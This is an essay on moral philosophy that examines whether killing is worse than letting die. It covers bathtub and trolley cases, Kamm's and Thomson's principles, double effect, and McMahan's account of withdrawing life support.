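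To illustrate with an invented formula, let *e* be the strength of an agent's excuse, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose that letting someone die is wrong to degree 100 × (1 − *e*), and that killing is wrong to degree 100 × (1 − *e*/10), because excuses count for only a tenth as much. With no excuse, both score 100. With an excuse of 0.9, letting die scores 10 and killing scores 91. The difference between killing and letting die matters greatly in this formula, but we could not detect it from the bathtub cases, because neither Smith nor Jones has any excuse.

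Quinn defends the doctrine in a similar way. He understands it as a claim about justification, so he can agree that Smith and Jones are equally to blame and still hold that the right not to be killed is harder to override than the right to be saved. To test that claim, we need cases in which the agents have a serious reason for what they do.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, gives a suitable pair of cases. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In the first case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late. In the second, the boulder is blocking Bob's only route, and he can get past only by pushing it down the slope, where it will crush Victor. Most people think Bob may refuse to use his car as a barrier but may not push the boulder.

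Bob's case suggests that killing is worse than letting die, while the bathtub cases suggest that it is not. Kagan concludes that we can't validly infer a general answer from such matched pairs. This is a problem for both defenders and critics of the doctrine. Killing seems harder to justify in Bob's circumstances, but his case leaves open why, and which other circumstances are similar.

The bathtub cases are just as limited when the victim is an animal. If Smith and Jones stood to inherit when an aunt's cat died, drowning the cat would probably seem no worse than watching it drown. But we could infer little from that about whether it would be permissible for either man to drown one cat to save several.

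### Tooley's symmetry principle

Michael Tooley's essay *An Irrelevant Consideration* (1994) uses the *moral symmetry principle* to support the view that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. The principle concerns a causal process that normally leads to an outcome E. Action A starts the process, and action B would stop it before E occurs. Neither action has any other morally significant consequences, and E is the only thing about the process that matters morally in itself. According to the principle, if the agents have identical motives, there is no moral difference between performing A and intentionally refraining from B. Tooley also uses the principle in an argument about kittens.

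Tooley illustrates the principle with two sons who independently decide to kill their rich, nasty father. One poisons the father's whisky. The other, who was about to do the same, discovers this and withholds an antidote he happens to have. The sons seem equally bad.

A case adapted from Philip Devine appears to refute the principle. A soldier repeatedly pushes a child's head under water to make a prisoner reveal military secrets, but the prisoner refuses. Both men act purely out of patriotism, yet the torturer's conduct seems much worse than the prisoner's silence. Tooley replies that the principle covers failing to interrupt a process that is already running by itself, not failing to prevent another person from starting or continuing one. Preventing someone else from acting, unlike refraining from acting oneself, interferes with another person.

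Helen Frowe argues against this reply in *Killing John to save Mary* (2007). Suppose Smith pushes a baby's pushchair down a hill towards a lake, and Jones does not stop the pushchair. Then suppose Smith pushes it across a flat park towards the lake, and Jones does not stop Smith. On Tooley's view, only the first case falls under the principle. But it is hard to believe that Jones's inaction is less bad in the park than on the hill, given that Smith has no right to push a baby into a lake.

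The appeal to interference is also a problem for the whisky case. The son with the antidote would frustrate his brother's plan by using it, just as Jones would frustrate Smith's by catching the pushchair. If it matters morally that a rescue would interfere with what someone else is trying to do, it should matter here too, and the two sons would no longer be a clean example of symmetry. Tooley could say that interfering with an act in progress is more serious than undoing its effects, but neither seems objectionable when the act is an attempted murder.

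Even if the principle is true, it may not threaten the doctrine. It applies only if neither action has morally significant consequences apart from E. This excludes Bob, who would die if he used his car to stop the boulder, and the driver who can save two people by running over one. Where E is a harm, the principle therefore covers only people who have no defence for causing or allowing it. Quinn could accept that these people are equally to blame and still defend the doctrine with the cases the principle excludes.

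### A say over one's own body

Defenders of the doctrine need a reason against killing that is not equally a reason against letting die. Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), argues that there isn't one. On his view, killing is wrong mainly because the victim ends up dead and so loses a good, his life. That is also the main reason it is wrong to let someone die, and if the reasons are the same, the two must be morally equivalent. Rachels admits that the argument is inductive, because everyone may have overlooked some subtle difference.

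Rachels applies this reasoning to a pair of cases from Richard Trammell. In one, a man will lose $1,000 to a thief unless he shoots a stranger. In the other, he can save a stranger by paying $1,000. Shooting seems much worse than refusing to pay. Rachels initially shares this intuition but loses confidence in it, because in both cases the stranger dies and the man keeps his money. However, the doctrine implies that outcomes are not all that matters, so the matching outcomes will not trouble its defenders.

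Quinn finds the missing reason in the victim's authority over himself. He distinguishes negative rights, against interference, from positive rights, to aid. If negative rights were no stronger than positive ones, it would be wrong for the driver to kill the man trapped on the road only if his loss would be greater than others' gain. That comparison would fully explain why she could not kill him, and his own say would make no difference. Quinn concludes that the man's body would then not really be his, but would seem to "belong to the human community", which could use it however did the most good.

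A right against being harmed gives a person a say over his body only if it depends on his wishes. If harming him were just as wrong when he had asked for it, he would have no more control over his body than he would without the right. Quinn also argues that a morality could not coherently give positive rights priority over negative ones, so he thinks negative rights must take priority.

Frances Howard-Snyder objects that many other rules would also give people a say. We could rank children's rights above adults' rights, or rights concerning the upper half of the body above those concerning the lower half. These rankings are arbitrary, but she thinks their rationale is no worse than Quinn's, because he has not identified anything about negative rights that makes them especially worth respecting. Quinn has shown that if anyone may use a person's body for the general good, it does not belong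 to that person, but he has not shown why the protection should depend on the distinction between doing and allowing.

### Imposing on other people

Kamm identifies two features of letting die that can make it more acceptable than killing. The victim loses only life he would have had through the agent's help at that time, and the alternative would be to interfere with the agent. She argues that people have a stronger claim, relative to the agent, to what they have independently of the agent's current efforts. If Bob killed Victor, he would take a life that Victor could have kept without him, whereas if Bob merely drives to hospital, Victor loses a life he could have kept only with Bob's help.

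Some killings have these features too, and Kamm considers them morally equivalent to letting die. On her view, the features therefore matter more than the verbs "kill" and "let die". Critics may ask why the second feature should matter so much when helping would take very little effort. A child who has slipped in the bath needs help for only a few seconds, and it is odd to regard the rest of his life as something Jones would be giving him.

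Woollard develops Kamm's idea to fill the gap in Quinn's argument. She starts from two of Kamm's cases, in which a driver swerves into a tree either to avoid hitting a pedestrian or to save somebody's life. The driver makes the same sacrifice in both cases, but in the first she makes it to avoid imposing on the pedestrian, whereas in the second the needs of the person in danger impose on her.

Woollard calls these causal and normative imposition:

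- An agent *causally imposes* on a victim when a chain of substantial facts (roughly, facts about some change or addition to the world) leads from the agent's action to an effect on something that belongs to the victim.
- A victim *normatively imposes* on an agent when the agent is required to make some substantial fact about her body or resources true for the victim's sake.

Woollard argues that something genuinely belongs to a person only if he is protected against both causal and normative imposition. My authority over my body would mean little if others could damage it whenever they needed to, or if I had to put it at their disposal whenever they needed it more. The constraint against doing harm protects people from causal imposition, and the permission to allow harm protects them from normative imposition.

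This answers Howard-Snyder because it explains why the line should fall between doing and allowing, and not between the upper and lower halves of the body. Someone who has a spare umbrella but lets the rain soak me has not violated my authority over my body, since that authority does not extend to the weather or other people's umbrellas. If it did, I would have a claim on their property and they would have less control over it.

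The protection has limits. A car still belongs to its owner even if she must use it to drive a heart attack victim to hospital, and people may talk near me although the sound makes my eardrums vibrate. But Woollard thinks protection that disappeared whenever something important was at stake would be protection in name only.

Woollard says her argument is conditional. If our bodies genuinely belong to us, some version of the doctrine is true. A consequentialist can reply that people should have considerable control over their own bodies because this usually makes life go better, and that they don't need their bodies to belong to them in any stronger sense. Woollard finds it highly implausible that nothing belongs to us in the stronger sense, but she acknowledges that a complete theory would have to explain why our bodies do. We would need the same explanation for an animal's body.

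Samuel Scheffler offers a different rationale, based on the agent's point of view. People who hold themselves to moral requirements undertake to regulate their own conduct, and regulating is something they do rather than merely allow. He argues that they must therefore accept a special responsibility for what they do, and that the requirements must reflect this. But deciding not to intervene is also a way of regulating one's conduct, as when Jones carefully keeps to watching while his cousin drowns. Bennett makes a related point against people who excuse letting die as mere non-interference. He considers it a muddle to treat "I could have prevented it" as similar to "I had nothing to do with it".

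### The weight of a whole life

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), McMahan aims to defend the distinction against certain objections, but he also suggests that the intuitions behind it may not be "so well grounded as one could wish". He is uneasy partly about the verdict in the roadside case, because he doubts that how the driver acts could matter more than a whole life.

Quinn and Woollard could reply that the driver refrains because the trapped man has authority over his own body, not because she wants to keep her hands clean. This makes the constraint seem less self-indulgent, but it raises the question of whether that authority is worth having. The blog post *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not important to the potential victims in the right way.

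A calculation supports the objection. Suppose the three people in the roadside case do not know who will be trapped on the road and who will be drowning, and each is equally likely to be in any position. Each has a two-thirds chance of surviving if the driver may run over the trapped man, and a one-third chance if she may not. People who cared only about staying alive would therefore want her to be allowed to run him over.

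Woollard considers why we should accept less of other goods in return for control of our bodies. She says that people act with their bodies, and that someone who always had to use hers for the greater good might no longer be an agent with goals of her own. This explains why people may sometimes refuse to help, but it is less clear that it explains why the driver may not run over the trapped man. A rule that allowed this in rare emergencies would leave most people free to pursue their goals for most of their lives.

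Psychological experiments give another reason to doubt the intuitions. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one plan as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same plan by saying that 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. People appear to mind a loss more than the absence of an equal gain, and some philosophers suspect that killing seems worse than letting die merely because it looks like a loss.

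Kamm answers with a case, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which everyone faces a loss. Poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours, and a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom. She can arrive in time only by driving over a sixth healthy person who is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to kill the one to save the five, so aversion to loss cannot be the whole explanation.

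### Famine and the cost of equivalence

Denying that killing is worse in itself than letting die means revising common attitudes to distant strangers. Foot called it nonsense to pretend that only the law distinguishes between letting people in poor countries starve and sending them poisoned food. Rachels thinks most people see such a large difference because they underestimate how bad it is to let someone die.

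Rachels imagines a starving child in the same room as a man with a sandwich he doesn't need. The man, whom he names Jack Palance after the film actor, can't be bothered to hand it over, and the child dies. Palance is a moral monster. Rachels asks how Palance differs from people in rich countries who could save a child by donating to famine relief.

Distance makes the child easier to ignore, but Rachels denies that people's location affects what others owe them. Donors cannot save all of the millions who are starving, but that does not excuse them from saving those they can. Nor are they excused because millions of other people could give instead. If Palance invited friends to watch the child die, each of them would be fully guilty rather than sharing the guilt.

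Rachels does not claim that this proves killing and letting die morally equivalent. Someone could accept what he says about Palance and still think that sending poisoned food is harder to justify than withholding a donation. But the argument weakens one common reason for accepting the doctrine, which is that people feel much less guilty about letting strangers die than they would about killing them.

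The equivalence view becomes more demanding when we apply it to one purchase after another. Trammell complains that it leads to an impossibly strenuous ethic. Rachels illustrates the complaint with someone about to spend five dollars on a record when the money would feed a starving person. Once he has given the five dollars away, the same reasoning applies to the next five, and so on, so he may almost never buy a record. Rachels quotes the philosopher Paul Grice, who once answered a critic, "See here, that's not an objection to my theory—that's my theory!" Rachels likewise accepts this demand as part of his view.

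Equivalence alone does not imply that people must give so much, because it could instead make killing easier to justify. Hill's later pair of cases shows how unattractive that would be. In one, a person spends $3,400 over four years on things like video games, fancy beer and dental work when the money could have saved a child. In the other, she gets the same goods for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Hill thinks the spending is permissible and the killing is not. Rachels would reject the first verdict but would surely want to keep the second.

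Rachels suspects that self-interest explains why people in rich countries disagree with him. They can easily avoid killing anyone, and a strict ban on killing protects them. Under a strict duty to feed the hungry, they would have to give up a great deal and would gain little, since they are in no danger of starving. If this is right, people who are in danger of starving should see less of a difference between killing and letting die. Rachels offers no evidence that they do, and calls the explanation a hypothesis.

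### Paralysis and the cost of the doctrine

The doctrine may also have an unwelcome implication. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that, together with some plausible facts about the distant future, it would require people to do as little as possible. Suppose a woman drives to the shops. She holds up other cars for a few seconds, which changes when their drivers get home, whom they meet and eventually who is born. Over the centuries, her trip will probably cause some fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened and prevent others.

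If harms and benefits counted equally, the deaths her trip causes and the deaths it prevents would roughly cancel out in advance, because she has no idea which will be greater. But if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, the deaths she causes count more against the trip than the deaths she prevents count for it. People will also die in accidents if she stays at home, but she will merely have allowed those deaths. The same is true of almost anything she might do, so it seems she should remain as passive as she can.

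One possible response is to deny that she does harm at all. Woollard notes that we do not usually say someone has done harm when the harm depends on a series of unlikely coincidences or comes about wholly through another person's independent will. Most of the distant effects of a shopping trip come about in one of these ways. But the response works only if these conditions matter morally, and Woollard leaves open whether they do or only affect how we talk.

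Charlotte Unruh replies by limiting the constraint. She argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the agent's behaviour increases somebody's *ex ante* risk, the risk before anyone knows what will happen. For all anyone can tell, the woman's trip is as likely to save a person living in 300 years' time as to kill him. It doesn't increase his risk, so it needs no special justification on his account. Burying leaky barrels of poison does increase the risk to whoever later lives on the site, so the constraint still forbids it, however far in the future the victims live.

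The trip to the shops slightly increases the risk to pedestrians along the way. The woman will still have to stay at home unless the constraint also exempts very small risks or allows ordinary benefits to justify them.

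## The trolley problem: when killing one to save five seems permissible

Anyone who thinks killing is harder to justify than letting die has to explain why it seems permissible, in some cases, to kill one person to save five. Philosophers call this the trolley problem because the best-known cases involve a runaway trolley, or tram. It began with a pair of examples in Foot's 1967 article.

### The judge and the driver

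In one of Foot's examples, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge punishes somebody for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the track ahead and one on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Both the judge and the driver can exchange one life for five, but Foot thinks we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while the idea of framing an innocent person appals most of us.

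The judge would also be corrupting justice, but this can't be the whole explanation. Foot imagines a private individual who kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal, and this still seems horrifying.

Foot's solution is that negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, are generally stricter than positive duties to help them. The judge must choose between killing one and letting five die, and he would have to breach a negative duty to help the hostages. The driver has a negative duty to the five men and another to the one man. He can't fulfil both, because he must kill either the one or the five, so he should do the least injury he can. If Foot is right, the driver's case is no exception to the doctrine of doing and allowing.

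The driver would kill the five even by sitting still, odd as that may seem. Kamm (2013) quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson's comparison with a motorist whose brakes fail as five people come into view (*Who Turned the Trolley?*). If the motorist takes his hands off the wheel and runs them down, he can't plausibly claim that he merely let them die.

### The bystander and the surgeon

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gives the choice to a bystander instead of the driver. The driver has fainted, and a man out for a stroll is next to a switch that would turn the trolley onto the side track. If he throws it, he kills the workman there, but if he doesn't, he only lets the five die, since he wasn't driving the trolley. Thomson thinks he may throw the switch, though perhaps he doesn't have to. If she is right, Foot's solution fails, because the bystander, like the judge, must choose between killing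 one and letting five die.

Thomson compares the bystander with a transplant surgeon, a case similar to Foot's doctor with the spare parts. The surgeon could save five patients who need organs by cutting up a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up and refuses to give up his life. Everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon may not do this. She asks why the bystander may kill one person to save five if the surgeon may not.

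A variation on the surgeon case also casts doubt on the other half of Foot's solution, that someone who will otherwise kill five may kill one instead. Suppose the patients' organs are failing because the surgeon carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If they die, he will have killed all five, but he still must not kill the young man to save them. Foot could reply that her principle covers only people who must choose between two killings here and now. The surgeon has already given the drug, whereas the driver has not yet hit anyone. Thomson asks why the present tense should matter so much.

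Kamm's version of the driver's case avoids this reply. The driver is still at the controls, and he can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge into its path. If he doesn't press it, he will drive into the five at that moment. Kamm thinks it is still wrong for him to press it. Foot's solution therefore seems too permissive about the driver, as well as too restrictive about the bystander.

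### The footbridge, the loop and the gas

Several other cases help show what counts in favour of the bystander's conduct. In the footbridge case, he is standing next to a very fat man on a bridge over the track. He can save the five only by pushing the man into the path of the trolley, which only a heavy weight would stop. Hardly anyone thinks he may do this. The main difference from the original case is that the man's body stops the trolley. Physical contact doesn't seem to make the difference, because Thomson thinks it would be just as bad to make the man fall by wobbling the handrail he is leaning on.

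The loop case restores the switch but joins the far ends of the two tracks to make a circle. The bodies of the five people would together stop the trolley before it reached the man on the other track, and he is fat enough to stop it before it reached them. If he weren't there and the bystander turned the trolley, it would go round and hit the five from the other direction. The bystander therefore needs the trolley to hit him, as in the footbridge case. Thomson admits that some people find this case more troubling than the original, but she can't believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

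In Foot's gas case, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. Manufacturing the gas seems wrong, even though the sixth patient's death does nothing to help the other five.

| Case | What the agent does to the five by not acting | Does the rescue depend on the victim? | Does the threat to the five kill the victim instead? | Common verdict on acting |
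|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Kills them | No | Yes | Permissible |
| Judge | Lets them die | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Bystander | Lets them die | No | Yes | Permissible |
| Transplant | Lets them die | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Footbridge | Lets them die | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Loop | Lets them die | Yes | Yes | Permissible, with more unease |
| Gas | Lets them die | No | No | Wrong |

None of the three differences in the middle columns matches the verdict in every case. The idea that one may redirect an existing threat comes closest, since it fails only in the footbridge case.

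### The doctrine of double effect

The *doctrine of double effect* is the claim that harm is harder to justify when the agent intends it, as an end or as a means, than when the agent merely foresees it. It doesn't imply that foreseen harm is always excusable. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. They didn't want their customers to die, but making a living doesn't justify killing people even as a side effect.

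The doctrine of double effect explains the verdicts on the judge and the driver well. The driver can save the five even if the man on the side track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives. The judge's plan, however, requires the innocent man's death, so if the hanging fails, the judge has to kill him some other way. Unlike Foot's solution, double effect also permits the bystander to turn the trolley.

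Double effect explains the gas case less well. The sixth patient's death is only a side effect of saving five others, so the doctrine seems to give no reason to treat the case differently from the driver's. Foot concludes that our reluctance to injure one person to help others matters much more than whether we intend the injury.

Another problem is what counts as intending a death. Foot describes a party of cave explorers whose leader, a fat man, gets stuck in the only exit as floodwater rises behind him. If the others blast him out with dynamite, they can hardly claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee that he will die. Defenders of double effect can say that his death is too close to what the explorers intend to be a side effect, but then they have to explain how close an effect must be to count as intended. The same problem arises on the footbridge, where the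 bystander needs the man's weight and would be glad if he survived.

The loop case is awkward for the opposite reason. As *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) explains, the bystander there seems to intend that the trolley hit the man, so double effect would forbid him to turn it. Thomson thinks turning it is permissible and concludes that we should give up the doctrine. A defender of double effect could instead deny that turning it is permissible. The extra track is a small change, but it makes the rescue depend on hitting somebody, and under double effect that dependence is important.

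Kamm tries to keep both the verdict and a role for intention. Her doctrine of triple effect distinguishes doing something *in order to* bring about a harm from doing it *because* the harm will occur. She imagines an air force that bombs a munitions factory, foreseeing that the blast will kill some children nearby. The raid is worthwhile only because the children's parents will be too distraught to rebuild the factory quickly. On Kamm's view, the air force doesn't intend the children's deaths, even though it wouldn't bomb the factory if they were going to survive. It would be wrong, however, to do anything extra to make sure they died.

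In the same way, the bystander in the loop case turns the trolley to get it away from the five, and does so because the man will keep it from coming back. He may not give it an extra push to make sure it hits the man. It is doubtful whether this subtle distinction fits the loop. Turning the trolley would be pointless if it came round and hit the five from behind, so the bystander seems to be relying on the collision as his means of saving them.

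Kamm also doubts that intentions determine whether an act is permissible. Suppose the driver turns away from the five only because he wants to kill the man on the side track, who is his enemy. We would think much worse of him than of a driver who turns to save the five, but it would be strange to say that he must therefore run over the five.

### Redirecting a threat

Thomson argued in 1985 that the bystander may act because he makes something that threatens five people threaten one person instead, and because his means of doing this don't infringe any stringent right of that person. When a burden is about to fall on people whatever we do, we may arrange for it to fall on fewer of them.

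This rules out both the transplant and the gas. The surgeon doesn't transfer the organ failure to the young man, and the hospital's fumes are a new threat. If lethal fumes were instead already drifting towards five patients from the building next door, Thomson thinks it would be permissible to deflect them towards a room with one patient in it.

In the footbridge case, the bystander makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five, but he does so by toppling the man off a bridge, which infringes the man's rights even if he lands unhurt. Turning a trolley onto a side track wrongs nobody if the trolley misses. The loop case passes both parts of the test because the extra track affects neither.

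Thomson suspects that throwing the switch wrongs the workman on the side track and infringes his right to life, although it is permissible. This would explain why people can feel uneasy about throwing the switch even when they think it is allowed.

Some rights are too trivial to make saving the five impermissible. Thomson is prepared to agree that the bystander may borrow the workman's nail file without permission if he needs it to work the switch. A more difficult case involves a mayor who has put picnic tables on a disused track and promised hospital patients that no trolley will ever run there. He can now save five workmen only by turning a trolley onto that track, where it will kill a patient eating lunch. Thomson thinks the mayor clearly may not turn the trolley, and was surprised to find that some people disagree.

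Thomson admits that it isn't clear to her why there should be a special exemption for redirecting threats. The workman is no better off being hit by a trolley that already threatened others than by one newly set in motion. *On What Matters*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, denies that the distinction between redirecting a threat and creating one has any moral significance. *Creating and Redirecting Threats* (2021) replies that a more precise version of the distinction, the Causal Sequences Principle, escapes his objections. Even if it does, it solves the trolley problem only when combined with a moral theory that explains why the principle should matter.

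Kamm questions whether redirection is necessary. Suppose we can't turn the trolley, but the five are sitting on a large turntable that we can swing out of its path. When they reach safety, their weight dislodges some rocks, which kill somebody else. The rocks are a new threat, yet she thinks we may swing the turntable.

### Kamm's account

Kamm looks for something that the turntable and the bystander's switch have in common. She contrasts them with a case in which a bystander can send a second trolley to knock the first one off course, but the second will run somebody over on the way. Sending the second trolley seems wrong, although the bystander would only be turning a trolley.

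Sending the second trolley causes the first to move away from the five, and that movement is itself their rescue. In the original bystander case, the same movement carries the trolley into the workman, so he dies as a result of the rescue itself, whereas the person under the second trolley dies as a result of something that only helps cause the rescue.

Her *Principle of Permissible Harm* generalises from this contrast. In rough form, it says:

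- We may do what saves a greater number if the lesser harm results from their being saved, from part of that good, or from something that amounts to it.
- We may not do so if something that is merely a means to saving them directly causes the lesser harm.
- Nor may we do so if we use a mere means to cause the lesser harm and that harm is itself a mere means to saving them.

The second condition forbids releasing the gas, and the third forbids pushing the man off the bridge. The word "directly" matters because Kamm thinks a hospital could release a harmless gas to cure five patients even if the resulting change in air currents carried germs to a sixth and killed him.

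Turning the trolley in the loop case is permissible on this principle because it frees the five from the only threat they faced at first. The collision only deals with a new threat created by the turning, which is the trolley coming back around. Kamm distinguishes this from a case in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the turned trolley will hit a man whose body will stop the tractor. Turning the trolley is impermissible on this principle in that case, because the tractor was coming anyway and so turning the trolley doesn't yet achieve any part of the rescue.

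Kamm acknowledges that the principle needs amending. Suppose the turned trolley rolls over a switch that stops the tractor, and kills a man only as a side effect. Turning the trolley seems permissible, but the principle doesn't permit it, because the tractor still threatens the five when the trolley moves away.

The principle may seem too intricate to be morally important, but Kamm suggests that a simpler idea lies behind it. When we turn the trolley, one person takes the place of others as a victim. When we push someone off a bridge or send in the second trolley, we subordinate him to the others, either by using him or by caring less about him than about using a helpful device. This idea is a more promising reason than facts about turntables, but it is only a suggestion. Until somebody works it out, the principle depends mainly on judgments about cases involving tractors and turntables,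 which many people may not share or hold with much confidence.

Kamm's approach also implies that it usually doesn't matter who turns the trolley. The workman stands in the same relation to the five whether the driver or the bystander kills him. The driver may have a duty to turn the trolley even if the bystander doesn't, but if the driver is permitted to turn it, the bystander probably is too. Thomson eventually disagreed.

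### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson argued that the bystander may not throw the switch after all. She gave him a third option, to send the trolley down another track where he is standing himself. Her argument runs as follows:

1. If someone wants to do a good deed and can pay what it costs, he may not make somebody else pay instead. So if the bystander could turn the trolley on himself, he may not turn it on the workman.
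2. Morality doesn't require him to give up his life for the five, so he may let them die.
3. If he would refuse to pay this cost when he could, he can't decently make the workman pay it when he has no chance to pay it himself. So he may not turn the trolley in the original case either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, for Thomson, a bystander who turns the trolley on the workman is like someone who steals a wallet to give the money to charity. Thomson thinks her argument applies even to a bystander who would sacrifice himself, because the workman need not be so altruistic and hasn't consented to die. She thinks the driver is different, because he will unjustly kill five people if he doesn't turn. This takes her back to Foot's solution.

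William Fitzpatrick, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that we already know stealing is wrong outside exceptional circumstances, and that a thief's reluctance to spend his own money isn't one of them. The trolley case may well be exceptional, which is why philosophers have spent so long on it. He argues that it must sometimes be permissible to sacrifice others when we wouldn't sacrifice ourselves. Morality can't demand that we give up our own lives, but we still have compelling reasons to limit the number of deaths.

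Kamm describes a case in which it seems clearly permissible to impose a loss on someone else that one would not, and need not, accept oneself. A woman has a life preserver that could save either five drowning people or one. If she needs it herself, she may keep it and let the five drown. If she doesn't, she may give it to the five and let the one drown, even though he objects. Thomson could answer that the woman only lets someone die. But then the objection to the bystander is that he kills, and his unwillingness to sacrifice himself adds nothing to it.

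The appeal to consent is open to a similar complaint. Shaver points out in *Character and the Trolley* that people know from the start that the workman hasn't agreed to die. Most of them still think the deaths of five people are worse, so reminding them of this is no new reason to change their minds.

Kamm thinks there is a stronger argument for Thomson's conclusion. A trolley is heading for eight people. The bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block the path he needs to save five others from an unrelated danger. Kamm thinks he should turn it right, even though this means letting the five die to avoid killing one. It is then puzzling that he may kill one rather than let five die in the original case. She suggests that failing to stop a trolley from hitting people differs morally from losing the means to rescue people, but doesn't consider this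 a complete answer.

Thomson's return to Foot's view leaves part of the problem unsolved, whether or not the bystander may turn the trolley. The driver would kill five people by doing nothing, yet it still seems wrong for him to stop the trolley by toppling a man from a bridge. Something other than the difference between killing and letting die must explain why he may steer the trolley into one person but may not topple someone into its path.

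### Whether the bystander refutes the doctrine

Parfit uses the bystander case against the doctrine of doing and allowing. He argues that if the bystander may turn the trolley, the fact that a threat is heading for one group rather than another is no reason against redirecting it. It would then seem not to matter that the bystander kills the workman by turning the trolley, but would only have let the others die by not turning it.

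Kamm answers with a version in which there are five people on each track. If killing and letting die were equivalent, the bystander could toss a coin to decide whether to throw the switch. But it seems clear that he must leave the trolley alone. Kamm concludes that the difference still counts in the original case, and that turning the trolley is permissible *despite* it.

This is a good reply to the claim that there is no reason against turning, but it doesn't show that the reason is strong. Even a very weak reason would be decisive when the numbers are equal. If the bystander may turn the trolley from five people towards four, the difference between killing and letting die seems to matter less here than saving one more life.

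It is also uncertain whether that difference is what makes turning wrong. In her lectures, Kamm considers a driver whose trolley is already heading for Joe and who could turn it towards Jim. She is inclined to think that the driver, like a bystander, may not toss a coin to decide. Yet he will kill somebody either way. Perhaps the fact that the trolley is already heading for Joe counts against turning it. If so, the case of five against five would still be evidence against Parfit's claim about redirection, but it would be weaker evidence for the doctrine.

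Even without Kamm's reply, Parfit's conclusion doesn't follow from the bystander case alone. The doctrine compares killing and letting die only when other things are equal, so it doesn't rule out killing one person to save five. The case refutes only the much stronger claim that killing one is always worse than letting five die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the trolley problem as a further challenge for people who accept the doctrine.

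They can't meet the challenge just by setting the threshold at five lives, because the surgeon would then be allowed to operate too. They have to either find a feature that makes the bystander's killing easier to justify than the surgeon's or decide, like Thomson, that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

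## Withdrawing life support: killing or letting die?

A patient will die within minutes if her ventilator stops. Her doctor decides that it is no longer doing her any good and switches it off. Suppose instead that her nephew, who wants his inheritance, slips into the room at night and presses the same switch. Either way she dies of the same lung disease, yet many people would say that the doctor let her die and that the nephew killed her.

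The doctor and the nephew differ in their motives and in their authority to decide, and both seem to be moral differences. If these differences are why we say that only the nephew kills, then that description can't explain why only the doctor may press the switch. Anyone who uses the distinction between killing and letting die to justify medical decisions needs a way to classify the two acts that doesn't already assume that one of them was right.

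### Nets, donations and respirators

Switching off a ventilator is a *barrier removal*, since it takes away something that was holding back a threat. Some barrier removals are plainly killings. In an example from McMahan's 1993 article, a man jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter sets up a self-standing net underneath and leaves to work elsewhere. Before the man lands, his enemy takes the net away. The enemy has surely killed the man, although he neither touched him nor caused the fall.

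In other cases, removing a barrier seems only to let people die. McMahan describes a client who has given her accountant full power of attorney. She learns that, through a misunderstanding, he is about to sign away 10% of her income to save people in a remote, impoverished village, and she phones to stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs this with a hospital case from Samuel Rickless. A doctor has just connected one patient to a respirator when five more arrive who will die without it. She unplugs the first patient, who dies, and uses the machine to save the five. The client and the doctor both act, and people die who would otherwise have lived, but it is natural to say that neither kills anyone.

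The respirator case is awkward for anyone who thinks these questions can be settled by counting the lives saved. Most people would not let a surgeon kill a healthy man to save five, yet taking a respirator from one patient to save five others seems much easier to accept. If taking it were an ordinary killing, the doctor would need a special excuse.

### McMahan's test

McMahan's explanation is that the client and the doctor withdraw help that they themselves were providing. On his test, removing a barrier is letting die if and only if the person who removes it also provided it and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. A barrier is self-sustaining if it needs nothing more from the provider, and operative if it is already keeping the threat away.

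The net shows why the test includes both whether aid is self-sustaining and whether it is operative. The net stands up by itself, so it is self-sustaining, but it is not yet operative because it protects nobody until somebody lands in it. If the firefighter drags it away to catch five other people, he lets the first man die. The enemy who removes it kills the man, because he didn't provide the net. The villagers' money is also inoperative while it is still in the client's account.

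McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, gives a case in which the aid is both self-sustaining and operative. An earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and a worker seals it before any toxic chemicals escape. Years later he removes the seal, and the chemicals kill someone. The worker had provided the barrier himself, but it was already protecting the victim without any further help from him. McMahan compares him to a rescuer who brings a drowning man ashore and then carries him back out to sea.

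A rescuer who gives up halfway is different. Suppose a swimmer is hauling a drowning man towards the beach when the man panics, claws at him and threatens to drown them both, so the swimmer shoves him off and gets away. The shove leads directly to the man's death, but McMahan thinks it absurd to call the swimmer a killer, because abandoning a rescue is one way of not saving someone.

The test needs a qualification for people who create the danger themselves. If a man poisons his business partner, keeps him alive on a machine and later switches it off, he allows the poisoning to become a killing, as does the woman who keeps quiet about the poisoned teapot. McMahan still classifies switching off the machine, taken by itself, as letting die.

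To apply the test to the ventilator, we have to decide whether a machine that runs unattended is self-sustaining. In 1993 McMahan held that mechanical life support is still in progress if it draws continuously on the provider's resources and prevents their use elsewhere. A hospital ventilator usually does both. A doctor who provided the treatment therefore lets the patient die by switching it off, while the nephew, who provided nothing, kills the patient by doing the same.

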